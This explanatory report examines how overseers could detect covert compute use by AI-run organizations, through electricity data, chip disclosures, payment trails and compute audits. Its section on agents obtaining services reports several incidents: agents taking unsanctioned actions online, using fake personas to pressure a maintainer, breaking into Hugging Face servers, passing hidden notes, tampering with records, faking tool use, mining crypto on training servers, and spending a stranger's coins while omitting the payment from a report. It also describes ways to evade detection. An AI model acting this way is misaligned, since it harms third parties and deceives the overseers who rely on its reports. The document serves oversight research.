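Inspectors use a large gap between the electricity supplied and the amount billed to decide which streets to search, and they have also used drones with thermal cameras to look for hot buildings. The utility loses money until it finds the cryptocurrency miner who is stealing power, so it has a strong reason to keep looking. If an AI-run firm paid for its power, there would be no gap, and the utility would have gained a good customer.

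China's experience is closer to that case because the country banned mining itself. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, estimated that China had 46 percent of the computing power behind Bitcoin in April 2021. After the crackdown began that spring, the estimated share fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022. The Cambridge researchers thought many miners had probably stayed in China and used foreign network addresses to hide their location over the summer.

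Later estimates suggest that mining persisted in China. In November 2025 Reuters reported estimates of China's share of global mining from two industry data firms, one of 14 percent and the other of 15 to 20 percent. Both are uncertain because mining companies' network addresses can make the share appear too high or too low.

Bitcoin mining worldwide drew roughly 10 to 15 gigawatts in early 2022, depending on the estimate, so a 21 percent share would have been 2 to 3 gigawatts. That is more than twice the power of Colossus 2, in a country whose government owns most of the grid. Chinese officials may have been able to find the miners, but some local governments had surplus electricity to sell and may have preferred not to look.

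The Cambridge estimates relied on mining pools rather than electricity records. Mining pools are services through which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools could see where their users appeared to connect from. As with cloud computing and AI models, the service provider's records were better than electricity records.

### Malaysia's plan to collect chip and power figures

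A disclosure law that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, announced on November 12, 2026, would give officials figures for both data centres' power use and their chip imports. Operators would also have to disclose their locations and their hyperscale customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies. Johari said the aim is to ensure that companies do not use the country for illegal trade, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government expects to present the bill in 2027, The Straits Times reports.

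Comparing the two figures could reveal a company that imported thousands of chips and then shipped them elsewhere. Johari said that tenants of Malaysian data centers had done this, though he had not yet seen documents proving it. Of the 117 approved data centers, 55 were operating.

Power alone cannot give a chip count, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains. Different chips have different power ratings, they often draw less than the rating, and the meter also counts cooling and other equipment. With total power *P*, the number of chips *N* is

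*N* = *P* / (*w* × *k* × PUE × *u*)

Here *w* is the chip's rated power, *k* allows for the rest of the server and the network, and *u* is the fraction of the rated power actually in use. Three plausible sets of values, all with *k* at 1.74, show how far the answers can differ for a site that draws 10 megawatts:

| Chip | PUE | Share of rated power in use | Chips implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1.4 | 100% | About 4,100 |
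| H100 | 1.4 | 100% | About 5,900 |
| H100 | 1.2 | 60% | About 11,400 |

An operator could declare 8,000 H100s, send 2,000 of them to another country, and still have a credible electricity bill. The planned law would make it even harder to compare declared chips with electricity use, because operators would only have to declare chips under US export controls, while the meter measures everything in the building.

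Electricity use is better for setting an upper limit on the number of chips running. If a company imported 10,000 H100s and its site drew 1 megawatt, it could be running at most about 1,100 of them, even on the table's lowest assumptions about power use per chip. The rest would be idle, in storage or gone. Officials would have to visit to find out which, because a long delay between delivery and installation can be innocent, as Megaspeed's unopened boxes showed. Once officials had carefully counted the machines, they could more easily interpret later changes in the electricity bill.

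Malaysia wants operators to pay for all the electricity they reserve. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would still pay for the other 50. The charge is meant to stop companies from reserving grid capacity years before they need it, but it would also make an empty data center expensive to keep as a cover for chip imports.

### Splitting training across small sites

A developer could evade methods that depend on size by dividing its chips among many small buildings. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly over very fast cables, so they need to be close together. Decentralized training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes, which an ordinary internet connection can carry.

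According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the largest published run using the leading method produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and the model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 44 times as many operations and GPT-5 about 138 times. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the gap to the newest models may be larger.

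The following table shows how long each run would take on H100s in one place, if they achieved 40 percent of their peak speed:

| Training run | Operations | 100 chips | 758 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 140 days | 19 days | 1.4 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 years | 2.2 years | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 53 years | 7 years | 193 days |

A training run the size of Covenant-72B would take less than five months on 100 chips in a single container, so nobody would need to split it across sites to keep it out of satellite images. A run the size of GPT-5 would take more than six months on 10,000 chips. A site that large would probably be visible, so splitting the run would matter.

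Rahman modeled such runs and concluded that they are feasible, though in one typical case the hardware would cost roughly three times as much as at a single site. Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B did better than the model assumed in several respects, which is encouraging for the model at that scale but does not test it at the scale of GPT-5.

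Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in 2025 that splitting up training would not help much, because a few companies own most of the chips and governments could follow their purchases. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted, it traced 15.7 million to a company. That leaves 4.5 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips could be truly unaccounted for. That would be enough for many training runs the size of GPT-5's, if one buyer could collect them.

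Splitting a project also creates other records, because it takes more chips in total and more leases, deliveries and technicians. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip should therefore remain useful even against small clusters. Rahman recommends rewards for informants and points to a US bill, already passed by the Senate, that would pay people who report illegal chip exports.

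### Running a finished model

An AI-run organization that downloads a finished model needs very little power to run it. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier download example fits in the memory of two H100s. Their share of a server's power is about 2.5 kilowatts, roughly the same as an electric kettle running continuously.

The two servers that could hold a trillion-parameter model draw about 20 kilowatts, or 29 with cooling. That is about 250,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what 24 average American homes use. A busy restaurant could use a similar amount. No method in this section would identify such a site unless its owner stole the electricity.

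An organization that rented the two servers would not receive an electricity bill for them. In a 10-megawatt data center, the servers would account for about 0.3 percent of the landlord's bill.

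## AI agents that obtain services themselves

The buyers in the cases so far were people, though some hid behind shell companies or used AI to write their messages. By 2026, AI agents had also obtained accounts, storage and computing power without being told to. They took most of these without paying, so the episodes are better evidence about who notices an AI system's unplanned activity than about how it would buy services.

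### Tests of renting and customer checks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a benchmark called RepliBench to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. To do so, it would need money, a server, a copy of its own weights and a way to stay on the server for a long time. Several of the tasks therefore test steps in obtaining services, such as renting compute from a cloud provider or passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require.

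When Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced *RepliBench* in April 2025, the best models could rent servers but struggled to pass the checks that providers run on customers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. On those 11, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent.

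According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the top five models of the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at copying themselves onto a server and staying there. So buying, when a supplier has a chance to notice them, was already among the easier steps.

The scores probably overstate what those models could have done in practice. The tasks are simplified versions of real purchases, and a real attempt would have to get through every stage undetected. If each of four stages succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 13 percent of attempts would get through all four. But the models behind the incidents of July 2026 are newer than these results and would probably score higher. AISI notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try any of this unprompted.

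### The 122 runs of July 2026

In July 2026, while running a cybersecurity exercise, AISI found that agents had opened online accounts nobody had asked them to open. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

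Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents went out of bounds in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and Scientific American reports that an agent left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, and some did.

The agents obtained free accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used a free file-transfer service. One agent invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. Because the accounts cost nothing, no bank or card company had a reason to check a name.

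The activity began on July 25, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of July 28, when its security staff got an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of traffic from the website receiving it. The operator of the sender's own network can often still detect that someone is using Tor. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring to follow the agents as they worked.

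The maintainer needed only the proposed code, not network records. AISI still cannot tell to what extent the agent interpreted its targets as part of a fictional exercise. AISI found no resulting harm but describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a difficult cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also taken over computing space that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds four accounts on four other public services.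 The agents bought none of this. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that somebody else was paying for every machine they used.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents, which began extracting credentials from its servers on July 11, and it locked them out on July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face reported that AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion and that it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The company could tell from the log that an AI system was responsible, but it did not know which model it was or who was running it.

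OpenAI could have known, and it had received warnings for weeks. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from Axios, and from Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of a conference talk by OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages | None known |
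| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage do not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes the store | Staff rebuild it, and cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether it is affected |
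| July 19 | An alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel credentials found in its investigation | It learns that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack |

OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were the attacker until that last exchange, nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and 69 days after the first note.

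Hugging Face had a log of the actions but could not identify their source from it, while OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with an attack on someone else. Evidence is often divided this way between a supplier's records and a customer's, though in this case both companies were willing to talk.

Hugging Face also came close to working out the agents' purpose. According to a summary of its investigation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions. But according to OpenAI, the transcripts show that most of the agents already had the answers and kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found them. The grader made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

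At OpenAI's request, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behavior, but only from July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around one in five looked into tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained faked tool use, ITWeb reports. An AI system's own account of its activity is therefore weaker evidence than a log kept by another company. But the agents also had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face, so they might have been able to tamper with its logs too.

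OpenAI has since reviewed older activity. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

### A public wiki and a stranger's wallet

The records of two smaller episodes were public. In one, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, and Fortune (2026) reports that about half of their accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, worked out where the edits came from, and the press reported its findings in early September.

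eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5 percent of the suspected agent edits to the wiki came from Microsoft's cloud. This was weak evidence of OpenAI's involvement, because Microsoft's cloud has many other customers. The account names also prove little, since anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher". Visits from network addresses associated with OpenAI were stronger evidence, and OpenAI later confirmed the finding. The edit history was public throughout, but hardly anyone read it.

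In the other episode, on June 26, an OpenAI model updating a cryptocurrency trading app had to publish code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This requires a small fee in test coins, which have no market value, and the model had none. It checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough coins, and paid from that account without the owner's permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that the model's written reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that it was acceptable.

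The OpenAI agent's final report to the user omitted the payment. OpenAI found it on September 25, 91 days later, while extending its monitoring to past activity, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts*. The blockchain had shown the transaction from the first day, but as a valid payment from a stranger's account, so a reader would have taken the stranger for the buyer. The sum was worthless, but drift is hard to see when, as in this case, an AI system obtains something without permission, the outside record names the wrong party, and the system's own report leaves the payment out.

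### Mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an AI agent diverted computing power its developers already had. A team at Alibaba was training the agent, a model called ROME that writes and runs code, by having it attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

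The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across runs. It then compared the times of the firewall alerts with training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs contained the commands that had started the traffic. The agent had used some of the graphics chips for mining and had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine, though no task required either.

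Matching the times is good evidence that the agent was the source, but the account is the team's own, and no outsider appears to have confirmed it. It also leaves out how many chips the agent diverted, for how long, and how much it mined. Mining normally pays out to a particular address, which might have shown who stood to gain, but the team does not identify one.

An electric utility would probably have missed the mining, because the chips were meant to run at high load anyway. Alibaba noticed it because mining software has to communicate with computers outside the network, and the company's firewall monitored that traffic.

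### Purchases on the owner's account

An agent with access to its owner's accounts can also buy things openly. In May 2026, someone told an agent to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the owner asked the hobbyists for donations.

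The five servers would cost about $240 a day at $2 an hour each, which is roughly Amazon's list price for that type. That is only a small part of the bill, so the rest must come from other charges.

AWS had an accurate record of the account, the machines and the price for the purchase made in the owner's name, but no particular reason to think that a program had placed the order. The owner noticed within about a day because the charge was large for them. A company that spends millions on cloud services might never have questioned the charge.

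Smaller purchases are easier to miss. In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, Smith (2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for cloud services he had not requested. Posta works with such systems for a living, yet he was not sure what else the agent had touched. This is a single anecdote.

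### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have tried out lawful buying over a longer period. *Project Vend* (2025), published by Anthropic, describes a Claude model running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

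The model ordered goods by email, but its messages went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without the model's knowledge. The actual snack suppliers therefore dealt with a company run by humans, and their invoices would not have mentioned an AI.

The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Staff spotted these mistakes quickly because they were also the customers and knew that an AI was in charge. When The Wall Street Journal later tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away much of its stock. People in both trials were watching for odd behavior, which an ordinary supplier would not do. Neither trial measured how many businesses already let an AI system do their buying.

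### What identity a payment carries

Several companies have built payment systems for agents, and they differ widely in how much they reveal about the buyer. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched one called x402 in 2025. It takes its name from code 402, "payment required", which the designers of the web's protocol reserved decades ago for a purpose like this. A purchase works as follows:

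1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a data file or an hour of computing.
2. The server answers with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that holds the keys to its digital money, signs a payment. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital coin whose value follows the dollar.
4. The server, or a payment company acting for it, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain.
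5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

The agent never has to open an account or give a name. The blockchain shows two addresses, an amount and a time, but generally not what the agent bought.

The card networks Visa and Mastercard, by contrast, both announced schemes in 2025 in which an agent pays with credentials tied to a cardholder, so that the merchant can recognize an approved agent and the bank knows whose money it is. Google's protocol for agent payments adds a signed record of what the user authorized.

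| Way of paying | Identity it carries | Who could connect it to a person or company |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cloud account or card | The owner, usually with no sign that an agent placed the order | The supplier and the bank |
| Visa's and Mastercard's schemes | The cardholder and an approved agent | The bank that issued the card |
| Google's protocol | The user's signed authorization, plus whatever the card, bank or crypto payment shows | The payment provider |
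| x402 | A wallet address | An exchange that sold the coins to a customer it had checked |
| Cryptocurrency sent to a hosting company | A wallet address, often with an email address | The same exchange, and perhaps the host |

The card schemes could make drift easier to notice than ordinary card payments do, because the bank could distinguish an agent's purchases from a person's. Google's signed record would be even more useful to an auditor, who could compare each purchase with the user's instructions. That comparison wouldn't work if the user had signed an instruction as broad as "buy what the business needs".

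It is much harder to say how much agents use these systems. The card networks' announcements list partners and pilot projects, which show interest but not sales. Promoters of x402 often cite the number of transactions, but one program can pay another a fraction of a cent thousands of times, even if the same person owns both. A better measure would be the value of purchases between unrelated parties, excluding tests and coin trading.

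#### Servers for cryptocurrency

Some hosting companies have accepted cryptocurrency for years and ask for little more than an email address. Others now advertise servers that an agent can rent without human help. These advertisements are not evidence that any agent has bought the service with money it earned, and there seems to be no independent count of such purchases.

ITWeb argues that little stands in the way of a "self-sovereign" agent, one that earns money, holds it in a wallet it controls, buys its own compute and copies itself to survive. The term comes from a March 2026 paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley. ITWeb says that all four abilities can already be bought and that building such an agent therefore needs no new research.

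This argument seems incomplete, because the agent would also have to cover its costs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, two H100s, enough to hold a 70-billion-parameter model, would cost about $2,900 a month, and 16, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model, would cost about $23,000. Claude could not make a profit selling office snacks in the first trial, though newer models would probably do better. An agent that stole its computing power, as in July, would avoid this expense, but the victim would have a reason to look for the agent.

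An agent that pays for hosting would also leave a trail of monthly payments from its wallet to the host. Companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the coins at a given address, so they could stop the payments without knowing who owned the wallet, but someone would first have to tell them which address to freeze.

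## What changes when the buyer is an organization run by AI

A payment trail shows who paid whom and how much, but not whether the purchase was wrong. In the smuggling cases, the law settled that question because the chips needed a license or the buyer was on a blacklist. An AI-run organization may need only ordinary services that anyone can buy. It may also use computers it already owns, spread its orders easily over many accounts, and have no human in charge who can explain those orders. These differences weaken the comparison with centrifuge parts to varying degrees.

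### Lawful purchases and no list to check them against

No government lists bookkeeping subscriptions or server rentals in Ohio as suspicious purchases, and drift is not an offense. A board that stops checking what its AI systems buy may not be neglecting its duties, though this is a prediction about the law, not a court ruling. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers tools that outperform human tax specialists and argues that directors who relied on them could probably meet their legal duties without paying a human to verify the work.

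Drift can also happen without any AI system disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states could move away from human interests while every AI system in them meets its own local goals. The same could happen inside the logistics firm described earlier. One system rents more computing power to improve delivery forecasts, another approves the cost because revenue covers it, and a third leaves it out of a monthly report that has to fit on one page. Each system has done its job, but the owner now has a large forecasting operation that no human asked for.

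Kulveit and colleagues also say that for many of the systems they discuss, people lack "external reference points" for measuring how well the system serves human interests. Their paper argues from history and economic statistics and does not measure drift in any organization. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

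An outsider can still look for purchases that don't fit the buyer, as with Janford, the property company that had never completed a property deal. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose making this check routine for large orders. The customer would declare its business and its planned use of the chips, and an accredited auditor would compare the declaration with business registers, annual reports and financial statements. For example, a biology lab's unusually high compute use could raise suspicion.

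They rate this check's effectiveness as low because a smuggler can set up a front company whose supposed business justifies the order. They based the rating on judgment rather than testing. A firm that has drifted may be easier to catch this way than a smuggler, because possibly nobody is trying to hide anything.

Lawmakers could also create the missing offense. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Under such a rule, a major purchase that no human had approved would be evidence of a violation. But they expect such rules to be stopgaps, because companies that could earn more by delegating to AI would have a strong incentive to get around them.

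### Few covert buyers among many customers

Looking for odd purchases works badly when very few buyers have anything to hide. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of covert buyers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If *c* of *N* buyers are covert, then

share of flags that are right = 0.9*c* / (0.9*c* + 0.01(*N* − *c*))

The accuracy of the test and all the cases in this table are invented:

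| Market | Buyers | Covert buyers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare material | 500 | 10 | 9 | About 5 | 65% |
| A cloud service | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A cloud service, with many more covert buyers | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |

About two in three flags in the market for the rare material are correct. In the first cloud example, the same test produces correct flags less than one time in a hundred. To match the rare-material rate there, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 20,000 honest customers.

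A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Such a test, if equally accurate, would narrow the roughly 1,009 customers flagged in the first cloud example to about eight covert buyers and ten others. But real tests are rarely so independent. A firm that is simply growing fast will have an unusual cloud bill, payroll and electricity bill for the same reason, so three flags may be little better than one.

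A flag from the first cloud test raises the chance that a customer is covert from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which could justify an emailed question but hardly a search of the premises. The table's last row shows that flags become more reliable if the problem spreads. Nobody knows how many organizations have drifted in this way, so it is unclear which cloud example is more realistic.

### Computing power the organization already owns

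A firm with its own data centers can redirect chips from one task to another without placing an order. Alibaba's ROME agent did this on a small scale when it mined cryptocurrency on its training servers. Running at 40 percent of peak speed for 30 days, 500 of a company's 10,000 H100s could perform about 5.1 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the Covenant-72B training run needed. Diverting them would involve no delivery or supplier's invoice, and the electricity bill would change little if the chips were normally busy.

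This matters most at AI companies, because they own or control large clusters and give their own systems unusual freedom. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), systems used only inside a company can receive permissions that outside customers never get, such as the ability to launch training runs or change experimental code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) predicts that AI agents may soon take over from researchers in deciding which experiments to run and whether to approve costly or hard-to-reverse steps such as a large training run. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, although a human set the direction.

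*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from METR, one of the groups that reviewed the attack on Hugging Face, covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to internal models and to nonpublic information about their use. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR considered it plausible that these agents were able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate on their own without any human knowing. This is an expert judgment based on unusually good access, not a report that such a deployment happened.

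However, few organizations own this much hardware, which makes the base rates more favorable. The estimate cited earlier was at most 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If 10 of them were hiding something and we applied the same invented test, about two in five of the data centers it flagged would be among those 10. Chips also have finite capacity, so undeclared work must displace other work or use idle time. Someone who knows what all the chips were supposed to be doing can look for discrepancies.

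### Orders spread over many accounts

Khan's middlemen could have divided the centrifuge order among ten workshops, but each would have needed drawings, metal, supervision and its own shipment. Opening another cloud account may take only a few minutes. A firm could rent 1,000 chips by taking 50 from each of 20 providers. Each provider would supply about 109,000 chip-hours in a 91-day quarter, while the firm would use nearly 2.2 million in total. If auditors checked only customers who used more than 500,000 chip-hours at a single provider, an invented threshold, they would miss the firm.

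Avellar and Grunewald expect buyers to try this and want cloud providers to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. To add up a customer's purchases, the providers would need a common way to identify the customer, such as a tax number or a verified owner. A firm could get around a check based on tax numbers by registering 20 subsidiaries, so the owner is the better identifier.

Splitting a purchase also hides it much better from suppliers than from anyone who can examine the buyer. A firm that pays in its own name has all 20 invoices in its accounts, and its bank may see all 20 payments. Providers can sometimes link accounts by their patterns of use, as Anthropic did with the distillers. A lawful firm has no obvious reason to use 20 providers beyond price or reliability, so the splitting is a reason to ask the firm about it.

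### Humans who do not know the answer

Prosecutors could build the chip cases partly because the people involved knew what they were doing. Zheng told Kelly not to mention China, and Sun pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. The director of an AI-run firm may have seen only a summary of what the firm did, and so might answer every question honestly and still be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labor may be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee closely.

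The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some direct evidence of how hard it is to work out what AI agents have done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A part-time company director would have much less chance of working out what the firm's agents had done in an ordinary month than these experts, who knew that an attack had happened.

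But an honest "I don't know" is useful evidence for someone looking for drift. An inspector could ask the director what the firm spent on computing last quarter and what it was for, then compare the answer with the bills. A smuggler can prepare a false story for such an interview, but a director who has lost track of the firm may not realize that one is needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) concerns a different danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. In that case, the people at the top would know the answer and have strong reasons to lie.

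The inspector would have to choose the questions carefully, because the head of an ordinary large company may not know its cloud bill either. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that humans set priorities and acceptable risks while agents choose the methods. On that view, a director who cannot name the firm's cloud provider may have delegated sensibly, but not knowing why the firm's computing has tripled would be more concerning. The inspector should also interview the director without the firm's AI systems supplying the answers.

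### Declared budgets checked against bills

To judge whether a purchase was unwanted, an outsider needs a record of what the humans wanted beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", but they neither define it precisely nor measure it. One simple definition would be

unsupervised spending = total spending by AI systems − spending that a human approved in advance

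A firm could apply the same idea to computing by having its directors declare a budget each quarter. Suppose the logistics firm's owner approves 100 H100s for route planning, or about 218,000 chip-hours, and the provider bills for 600,000. The extra 382,000 chip-hours equal about 175 chips running all quarter.

Avellar and Grunewald describe most of the necessary bookkeeping in their proposal for "compute provisioning audits":

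1. The cloud provider collects its allocation logs and billing records for each customer.
2. It converts the chip-hours into operations, allowing for the share of peak speed actually used.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year.

They designed these audits to enforce possible limits on how much computing foreign customers can rent, so checking use against a budget set by the customer's own directors would be an addition to the design. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, again without a test. Because reports would come only twice a year, use above the budget could also go unnoticed for up to six months.

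The obvious weakness of checking bills against a budget is that an AI system may write the budget. If the owner signs a request for 600,000 chip-hours without understanding it, the bill will match the budget and the check will reveal nothing. A budget for "whatever operations require" would be equally useless, because almost any bill would fit it.

For an organization with its own chips, the equivalent is compute accounting. The inspector measures how much work all the chips did, then verifies the operator's declared uses. If the verified uses account for nearly all of that work, too little capacity is left for a large hidden project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that operators produce receipts for their workloads. A developer could then prove that it had not trained a model above some size, without revealing what it had done instead.

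Accounting for computation is less exact than reconciling a bank account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An honest operator might therefore declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could give the same explanation for 5 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations used for something else, enough for about ten runs the size of Covenant-72B.

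Inspectors also have to assume how efficiently the chips worked. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × efficiency)

An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40 percent efficiency, it would take about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who assumed 50 percent efficiency would allow only 5.6 million hours and treat the other 1.4 million as unexplained. Assuming a higher efficiency makes it harder to hide work but causes more false alarms.

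This accounting also covers only the clusters the inspector knows about. It was designed for international agreements, in which one government checks another. Owners who want to know what their own AI systems are doing could use it much more easily, since they can order their staff to open the logs.

### Reports of large training runs

A law could require companies to report every training run above a set size, including the number of operations, the dates and the person who approved the run. If an inspector then found an unreported run above that size, the company would have broken the law regardless of what anyone intended or whether its managers knew about the run. Existing laws do not reliably cover this kind of work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines four regulatory frameworks and finds gaps in all of them that could let internal use of AI systems escape the intended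 oversight.

A company could leave a training run out of its reports and say the chips were answering users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to catch this. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

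The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

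These results were measured, but on power data from a simulation. In a real building, the operator would also have to allow the meter. The method relies on how the power draw changes over time, which a monthly electricity total would not show. It is aimed at large-scale training, so it would not reveal that the logistics firm had drifted while using a finished model.

### Auditors who can read the usage records

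Outside auditors could compare an organization's account of itself with its internal logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they sample logs at random, compare public and private documents, and offer employees protected channels and rewards for reporting, to look for AI systems that a company had not shown them. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

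Auditors may not always need access to the AI model. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), AI companies are reluctant to grant access to their models, but more data or computing power may make some important audits possible without it. For detecting drift, the most useful data could be routine records, such as invoices, job logs and the names of the people who approved them.

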